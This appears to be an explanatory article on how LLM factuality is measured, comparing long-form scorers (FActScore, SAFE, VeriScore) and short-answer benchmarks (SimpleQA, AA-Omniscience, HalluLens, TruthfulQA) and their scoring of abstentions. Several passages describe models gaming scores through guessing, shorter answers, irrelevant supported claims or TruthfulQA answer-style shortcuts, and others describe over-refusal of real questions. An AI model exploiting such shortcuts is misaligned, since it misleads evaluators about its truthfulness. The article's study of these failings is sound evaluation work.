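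A training method that shortens answers may remove true claims along with errors. Answer C has lost 13 true claims and seven errors, while D has lost only errors, but their precision is almost the same, so a developer who reports only precision can't tell them apart. F1@32 separates them, but it also ranks C below B, and someone reading about a drug's side effects might well prefer C's one error in 20 claims to B's eight in 40.

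A model's precision can rise without any training if its answers get shorter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put a false statement into the first sentence, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate. Their preferred explanation is that the model states what it knows best first, then has to fill the remaining space with less certain details. If tuning cuts a model's biographies from 500 words to 100, a four-point gain in precision could come entirely from the change in length.

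F1@K counters this advantage, but the score depends heavily on $K$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of *supported* claims, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64 for LongFact, and *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100. Answer B would score 0.89 with $K = 32$, 0.62 with $K = 64$ and 0.46 with $K = 100$. Answer A would score higher than B if $K$ were 6 or less.

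The choice of $K$ also affects the scores of real models. Bang and colleagues report SAFE results on LongFact in which Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 when $K$ rose to 178. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models from the comparison could change the median enough to shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A developer should therefore fix $K$ before the test and use the same value for the original and the tuned model.

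Chen and colleagues don't use $K$ because they consider it a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain. They instead report precision alongside detail level, the number of supported claims. Answer B scores 0.80 with 32 supported claims and answer C scores 0.95 with 19, so readers can see the trade-off between precision and detail.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, one tuned model answered most AlpacaFact prompts with only a word or so. Its precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

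### How well do the scorers agree with people?

Researchers judge these programs by how closely they match human checkers. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography, and pairs of freelancers agreed on the labels for 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for every model. One version gave ChatGPT 58.7%, compared with 58.3% from humans, but gave PerplexityAI, a system with web search, 61.6%, compared with 71.5% from humans. Another nearly matched the human score for PerplexityAI but rated ChatGPT seven points too high.

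A scorer's average can also be accurate when some of its verdicts are wrong, because false claims marked true offset true claims marked false. Tuning can upset that balance by changing how a model writes, and part of a measured gain would then come from the scorer's errors.

Zhao and colleagues compared scorers claim by claim. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict served as the truth. The researchers' own scorer, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

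| Scorer | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's agreement with the human raters is low partly because it checks whether one Wikipedia page supports a claim, while the raters checked whether anything on the internet did.

The cost of running VeriScore depends on the models it uses. With OpenAI's models, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. They then trained open models to do the same work on their own hardware. Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel on a large cluster of GPUs. They used this faster version, which also uses different models, only for training. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore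 with GPT-5, so its scores may not be comparable with the original version's.

In the most recent human check of VeriScore, by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two researchers agreed on only 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

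If those rates held everywhere, a model with a measured precision of 35% would have a precision of about 57% as judged by humans, because humans would accept 35% of its rejected claims. A measured gain of 5 points would correspond to a real gain of about 3. This correction assumes that tuning leaves the error rates unchanged. A model that learned to choose better-documented facts could score higher on VeriScore without becoming more truthful, because the program would wrongly reject fewer of its claims.

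A scorer that agrees with human labels on one kind of text may not agree with them on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six other types of hallucination metric on dialogue and question answering. Most agreed with human labels on some datasets but not on others, and GPT-4 used as a judge did best on average. Developers can check a scorer on longer and more varied text with FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as 400 long answers with human annotations of both the extracted claims and the verdicts.

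### Where the scorers go wrong

Some errors arise when the program extracts claims. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Since every claim has equal weight, easy or repeated claims can raise precision without making the answer more informative. Human raters preferred the claims VeriScore extracted to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, although the comparisons left out SAFE's relevance check.

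VeriScore still doesn't extract claims reliably. The two people in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed that 24 of the 300 extracted claims weren't claims. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims both times.

Other errors come from missing evidence, which is a bigger problem with obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited about 20,000 claims from encyclopedia articles that a language model had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. A claim that nobody can verify may still be false, so these figures don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model wasn't asserting more falsehoods. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the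 most obscure. All of the people in the test had Wikipedia pages. Short pages might explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

The source used to check claims can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in biographies against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With the Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. *FactAlign* reported a much smaller effect when it replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the number found using Google, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But *FactAlign* searched across Wikipedia instead of relying on a single article, and correlation can be high even when all the scores are too low.

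Evidence can also be out of date. For one of their tests, Amatya and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which can't support correct claims about later events. Web search avoids this problem, but its results change over time, so a developer should score the original and tuned models at the same time.

A supported claim may also be irrelevant to the question. Zhao and colleagues considered SAFE's relevance check unnecessary because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. Amatya and colleagues tested other models and found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers. When they stopped counting these claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact. The true drops are probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals. Still, if the scorer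 used in training has no relevance check, a model can learn to raise its score by adding supported but irrelevant claims.

A scorer that checks claims one at a time can miss what they mean together. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that the victory strengthened the reputation. Similarly, "The mayor took office in May" and "Crime doubled that year" could both be true, but together they suggest that the mayor was to blame.

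Omissions can mislead too. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that correctly says she was removed from the line of succession but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. The biography still has high precision. F1@K would penalise it only for having too few claims, and any other supported claims would make up the number. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks for omissions more directly by comparing answers with a list of reference facts. If the list included Mary's restoration, the comparison would reveal the omission, though it wouldn't help with the mayor example.

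## How do short-answer benchmarks score errors and “I don't know”?

A question such as "In what year was Marie Curie born?" has one short answer, so a scorer can compare the model's reply with a reference answer instead of extracting claims and searching for evidence. The scorer still needs a rule for replies such as "I don't know". Tuning a model for factuality can make it abstain more often, and the rule determines whether that raises or lowers its score.

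### SimpleQA's three outcomes

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers worked at OpenAI and are a different team from the one that built SAFE. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two trainers disagreed. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources conflicted.

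A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A reply that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of these grades and disagreed with two.

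If a model gets $c$ questions right, gets $i$ wrong and doesn't attempt $n$, its main scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+n}, \qquad \text{correct given attempted} = \frac{c}{c+i}, \qquad F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

A model can raise its accuracy by guessing whenever it is unsure, and it can raise the share of attempted questions it gets right by answering only the easiest ones. The F-score is the harmonic mean of these two measures, so neither strategy is as effective at raising it.

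A model can still raise its F-score by guessing. Wei and colleagues note that answering always improves the score on average when the model has a better than even chance of being right, but guessing can also help at lower odds. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the formula's denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right.

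In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and didn't attempt the rest. Their F-scores were close (38.4 and 35.0), though GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that almost a third of all its questions asked for a date. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source, balanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 questions.

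The researchers also changed the instructions for the grading model. The reference answer for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the original grader marked a reply of 8,333 wrong. The new instructions give an acceptable range for such numbers, here from 8,199 to 8,365. They also count a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted instead of incorrect. If a model has learned to hedge, the same replies could therefore count as errors under one set of instructions and abstentions under the other. A developer should grade the original and tuned models with the same instructions.

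In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score on the new benchmark, 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3, even though 54.1% of the answers it attempted were correct, almost the same as Gemini's 55.9%. Claude scored lower because it attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while Gemini attempted 98.9%.

### AA-Omniscience: subtracting wrong answers from right ones

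*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that penalises errors directly. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program built on GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

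The grader has a fourth category for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. With $p$ partially correct answers and $a$ abstentions, the Omniscience Index is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right.

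Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (with high reasoning effort) had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which works out to an index of about 0 for Grok 4 and about −10 for GPT-5. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but point out that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest subtracting half a point for each error, instead of a full point, in a later version. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25, compared with 0 for one that refused everything.

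Scores have risen quickly. Soon after the launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new high of 13. By late April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) but an index of only 20. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy (67%), second with 43. Artificial Analysis now labels the benchmark version 1.1, so changes to the test could account for some of the increase.

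MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model that size can probably answer few of the questions correctly, yet it almost never gave a wrong answer, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer and perhaps many that it could. A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is useful.

### One tuned model, several verdicts

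Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions. Before tuning, the model gets 400 right and 550 wrong, and abstains on 50. After tuning, it gets 370 right and 230 wrong, and abstains on 400. The last column of the table shows the expected result if 350 of the original model's answers were instead changed to abstentions at random, leaving about 253 right and 347 wrong.

| Metric | Before tuning | After tuning | Random refusal |
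|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.0% | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| Correct given attempted | 42.1% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| F-score | 41.0% | 46.3% | 31.6% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −15.0 | +14.0 | −9.4 |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 91.7% | 36.5% | 46.5% |

After tuning, the model improved on four of the five metrics, and right minus wrong rose by 29 points. The margin of error on that gain is only about 7.6 points, even if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. Accuracy fell by three points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that tuning made the model slightly worse. But the margin of error on that fall is about 4.3 points, so it could be noise.

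Assuming its other answers stayed the same, the tuned model in this example withdrew 350 answers, of which 30 were right and 320 were wrong. It became better at declining questions it would get wrong. It therefore makes fewer false claims, which improves factuality as defined here, but a developer shouldn't describe this as an increase in knowledge, because the model learned nothing new.

Random refusal also improves two of the metrics. Right minus wrong rises from −15.0 to −9.4 because the original model was wrong more often than right, so declining at random removes more errors than correct answers on average. The hallucination rate falls by half. But the share correct given attempted doesn't improve, because the model isn't choosing which questions to decline. If a developer publishes all three counts, readers can calculate any of these metrics and check for this problem.

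OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, but subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives it −51, compared with −4 for the newer model.

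### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring by accuracy is one reason models keep making things up. Their argument begins with the first stage of training. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this stage to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

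Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while an error and an abstention both earn 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

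They therefore think that new hallucination benchmarks won't solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks that developers compete on reward guessing. They propose adding an instruction to the questions in those existing benchmarks. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a chance $q$ of being right can expect

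$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it. This is zero when $q = t$ and positive when $q$ is larger, so the model does best by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, which gives the same score as right minus wrong. With $t = 0.75$ it is 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and with $t = 0.9$ it is 9.

At $t = 0.75$, the original model in the worked example scores $400 - 3 \times 550 = -1{,}250$, or −125 per hundred questions. The tuned model scores $370 - 3 \times 230 = -320$, or −32 per hundred. Tuning greatly improved the score, but the model would still do better by refusing every question, which scores zero, because only 62% of its attempted answers are right, below the 75% needed to break even.

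The comparison between the two versions depends much less on the threshold. Only 30 of the 350 withdrawn answers, or 8.6%, were right, so the tuned model scores higher at any threshold above 8.6%. Below that, losing the correct answers lowers its score more than avoiding the errors raises it. A developer can calculate this break-even threshold for a real pair of models and ask whether the intended users would want an answer with, say, a one in ten chance of being right.

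These calculations apply the penalty to answers that the model gave without being told the threshold. In the test that Kalai and colleagues propose, the prompt states the threshold, so the model might abstain more often when it is high. They suggest running the test at several thresholds to see whether the model adjusts its behaviour correctly, which they call behavioural calibration. The paper's successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), repeats the case against accuracy as the main score.

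### Objections to a stated threshold

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong film date, but the same penalty applies to both. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the user and the application. They argue that stating the threshold at least makes the test fair, since the model can adapt to it. A developer testing a model for one application, such as a medical assistant, may find it easier to choose a suitable threshold than the designers of a general benchmark would.

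A high threshold can also give strange rankings. In the example, a model that never answers ranks above one that gives 370 correct answers and 230 wrong ones. That ranking could be reasonable if errors are dangerous, but a student looking for leads to check would probably prefer the second model. Reporting results at several thresholds shows which model suits which users.

A more serious problem for construct validity is that the score now depends not only on factual knowledge but also on how well the model estimates its own chance of being right and follows an instruction that involves a probability. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers, the models were consistently overconfident, although their stated confidence rose with accuracy. A low score at $t = 0.75$ could therefore come from poor knowledge or overconfidence. Accuracy at $t = 0$,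 where the model is told to make its best guess, helps to separate the two.

The mathematical argument also shows only the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers' efforts to do well on benchmarks. The poor launch results on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions favoured abstaining, fit the theory that models had learned to guess, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

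Three categories don't cover everything a careful model might do. It could answer "in the 1860s" when it is unsure of the year, ask which Marie Curie the user means, or leave one doubtful detail out of a long answer. Kalai and colleagues call the three categories a "false trichotomy" but think they are better than two.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers face the same scoring choice when they train a model. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards in online reinforcement learning. The binary reward is the same for an abstention as for a wrong answer. The ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

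The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and seven wrong answers. The binary reward scores all eight the same, so training does not favor the abstention. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. In groups that also contain correct answers, the binary reward makes both abstentions and errors less likely. *TruthRL* found that the binary reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while the ternary reward preserved it.

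*TruthRL* tracked abstention separately in different kinds of groups, because neither accuracy nor the overall abstention rate could show whether the model's abstentions were useful. Accuracy gives the same score to an abstention and an error, and a model that refused at random would also have a high abstention rate. With the ternary reward, the model abstained more over time in groups where abstaining was the better choice, and less in groups that contained at least one correct answer. This suggests that it was learning when to abstain.

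A developer using DPO could build pairs with the same ordering, in which a correct answer beats "I don't know" and "I don't know" beats a wrong answer. But a preference pair records only which answer is better, not by how much, so the developer can't set a penalty of 1 or 3 directly. How cautious the model becomes would depend on other choices, such as the proportion of each kind of pair. The developer would need a test that distinguishes all three outcomes to find out whether the model had become too cautious.

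### Questions that the model should refuse

HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, separately tests questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. Its PreciseWikiQA task has 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages. It counts every abstention as a false refusal, because nearly all models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. A program writes new questions for each test so that models can't memorise them, and scores varied by only about one percentage point between sets. Another task, LongWiki, checks the claims in long answers against Wikipedia.

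The NonExistentRefusal task consists of questions about things that don't exist. The researchers made 8,000 names by mixing parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also used language models to invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and checked with a web search that none existed. The false acceptance rate is the share of these questions that the model answers as if the thing were real.

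| Model | False refusals | Wrong when it answers | Correct out of all questions | False acceptance of invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 86.4% |

These models date from 2024, but the results show why the two tasks belong together. A developer who tested only for false acceptance could mistake a general habit of refusing for an ability to tell real things from invented ones. Llama-3.1-8B rarely accepts an invented thing, but it also refuses 83.1% of the questions about real things. Bang and colleagues report a similar problem with Google's Gemma models, which refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

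The first three columns contain another reversal. GPT-4o has a much higher share of correct answers than Llama-3.1-405B, but the figures imply that it scores lower when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, at about +9 per hundred compared with +20 for the Llama model. HalluLens defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among those the model attempts, so it isn't comparable with the Omniscience hallucination rate. In the worked example, tuning would lower the rate from 57.9% to 38.3% by the HalluLens definition and from 91.7% to 36.5% by the Omniscience definition.

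More recent models still vary widely in how they treat invented things. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up microbe names and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models treated anywhere from 0.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 92% of the names as real. But Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano was right on only 24.2% of the SimpleQA Verified questions it attempted. A model that recognises invented microbes evidently won't always recognise the gaps in its knowledge of real people and events.

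### Recall, search and supplied documents

The benchmarks above test what a model can recall without help. Using a search engine or a supplied document takes other skills, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests separately. Its Parametric part tests recall, its Search part gives the model a search tool, its Grounding part asks for answers based on a supplied document, and its Multimodal part includes images. The Parametric questions cover facts that many users have shown interest in, and Wikipedia must support every answer. The facts either don't change or belong to a stated date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

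A model can be more faithful to a source text than another model and still get more of its attempted answers wrong when it has to recall facts. Bang and colleagues cite a December 2024 leaderboard of summaries on which GPT-4o contradicted or went beyond the source text in 1.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for Llama-3.1-405B. On PreciseWikiQA, which tests recall, GPT-4o got 45.2% of the answers it attempted wrong, compared with 26.8% for the Llama model.

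A developer should test the model with the same resources it will have in the setting the claim is about. If the preference pairs trained a model to abstain when its memory fails, the test should measure recall, with search turned off. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, which would leave almost no room for tuning to show an effect. If the pairs favored answers that agree with a supplied document, a test like FACTS Grounding is a better match. If users will have search, the test needs questions that remain hard with search and a score that counts abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

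## Is TruthfulQA a test of factuality?

Many evaluation suites include TruthfulQA, and developers often cite it as evidence that a model has become more truthful. Its questions mostly cover common misconceptions, such as health myths and famous misquotations, so a model can score higher without recalling more facts or writing more accurate biographies.

### What the questions were built to catch

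*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. (A different Lin led the FLAME experiment.) One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through your digestive system, but a model's training data from the web probably also includes the claim that they grow into watermelons in your stomach. A model that repeats this claim produces what the researchers call an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is likely to occur in text like its training data.

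*TruthfulQA* (2021) tried its first questions on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and kept mainly the ones it got wrong, which left 437. It then added 380 more without testing them first. The preprint acknowledges that questions chosen this way may exploit weaknesses other than a tendency to imitate human falsehoods. For example, an oddly worded question might trip up a model that would normally reject a myth.

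A SimpleQA question, such as who received a particular award in 2010, mostly tests whether a model has learned an obscure fact. The right answer to TruthfulQA's question about eating watermelon seeds is in nearly every model's training text, so that question tests whether the model gives the right answer or the popular wrong one. The best model that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers had expected this because a larger model learns its training text better, including its falsehoods.

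Preference tuning might therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to reject myths, without improving its recall of obscure facts. It might also teach the model to stop inventing birth dates and leave the score unchanged.

### Four ways to score an answer

TruthfulQA was designed for free generation, in which the model writes a short answer. A person or a grading model then judges whether the answer is true and, separately, whether it is informative. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truth but a low one for informativeness.

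Some researchers replace the grader with BLEU or ROUGE, two formulas that measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answers, not whether the answer is true. If the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "Canberra" shares only one.

The two original multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, don't require the model to write anything. For MC1, a program takes one correct reference answer and several incorrect ones, and calculates how probable the model finds each as a reply to the question. The score is 1 if the correct answer is the most probable, and 0 otherwise. MC2 uses several correct answers and measures their share of the total probability:

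$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} p}{\sum_{\text{true}} p + \sum_{\text{false}} p}$$

Suppose the watermelon question has two true reference answers, "They pass through your digestive system" and "Nothing happens", and two false ones, "You grow watermelons in your stomach" and "You get sick". The model gives them probabilities in the proportions 30, 25, 35 and 10. If MC1 uses the first true answer, the model scores 0, because the first false answer is more probable. Its MC2 is 55/100, or 0.55. If tuning raises the first proportion from 30 to 36 and doesn't change the others, MC1 rises to 1, while MC2 rises only to 61/106, or 0.58.

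An official binary version of TruthfulQA, released in January 2025, has the model choose between one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. It has 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions have no suitable incorrect answer. Random guessing gets about half of them right.

### Finding the answer without the question

The authors released the binary version in reply to a criticism of MC1. Many researchers had started showing models all the options at once, instead of calculating the probability of each one separately. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on this form without seeing the question. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner.)

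The tree uses two rules. The first drops any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. For a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options include "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", which mean the same thing, so both must be wrong. The second rule picks the option least like the others. The tree then uses whichever rule leaves fewer options and chooses at random among them.

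Turner got the 79.6% by applying the rules by hand to 256 questions. A colleague later pointed out a logical mistake, and Turner acknowledges the figure may be slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, the score was 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The rules depend on seeing the options together, so they don't work when a program calculates each answer's probability separately.

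The TruthfulQA team compared models on the old and binary versions. The scores correlated closely, and nearly every model did better on the binary version. The team argued that models probably weren't using the tricks much, because capable models would then have done better on the old version, which gave them more options to compare.

This argument rules out heavy use of the tricks but not light use, because guessing also works better with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the binary one. If it instead picked the odd one out whenever it didn't know the answer, which worked 73% of the time in Turner's sample, it would score about 89% on the old version. A model that did this on only a few questions would still score higher on the binary version.

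The binary version has its own shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of held-out pairs. Some of that accuracy could come from real knowledge, though, since you can tell that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs without reading the question.

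In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ruled out knowledge by having a simple statistical classifier label answers as true or false from their wording alone. It used six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are and how often they repeat. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful clue. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

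The classifier's 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, 66.9%. Namjoo and colleagues caution that the two figures measure different things, because the leaderboard scores answers to questions and the classifier never sees a question. The leaderboard also can't include the strongest models, since recent models come close to human performance on the binary version of TruthfulQA. The researchers add that negation is often appropriate, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "No".

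Even so, the clues could distort a test of preference tuning. If the preferred answers in a developer's pairs contain more negations and hedges than the rejected ones, the model could learn to favour that style. It would then choose more of TruthfulQA's true answers without learning anything about which claims are true.

A developer can check for this with a cleaned set from Namjoo and colleagues, who removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern until the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, leaving 476 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on the full and cleaned sets (a correlation of 0.915), though rankings on random subsets of the same size matched the full set's slightly better on average (0.961). So the clues don't seem to explain most of the differences between those models. But they could still explain a gain from tuning, so a developer should measure the gain on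 both sets.

TruthfulQA's answers are also risky as training data. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new pairs about misconceptions in which the false answer has the negations, hedging and extra length, and kept 131 after checking them against sources. They trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the internal representations of nine language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA was right on only 26.7% of the new pairs, well below chance, so it must have learned the style. The one trained on the cleaned set was right on 45.0%. The cleaned data significantly improved five of the nine classifiers, and it made no significant difference to any of them on ordinary pairs, where the style wasn't reversed.

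Other benchmarks with paired answers can be worse. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so length alone is enough to identify most of the false ones.

Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the multiple-choice options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On difficult maths problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a program that verified the answers (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Multiple-choice scores on the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options they couldn't have produced themselves. Matching is probably harder on TruthfulQA, where a true answer can take many forms, but this method is close to the free-generation test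 that TruthfulQA was originally intended to be.

### General capability

Another criticism is that TruthfulQA mostly measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models' MC1 rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with their rankings by this score, and 0.83 with training compute. Among 27 base models, which had no chat training, the correlation with capability was 0.70. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so among chat models MC1 tracked capability about as closely as a typical capability test does.

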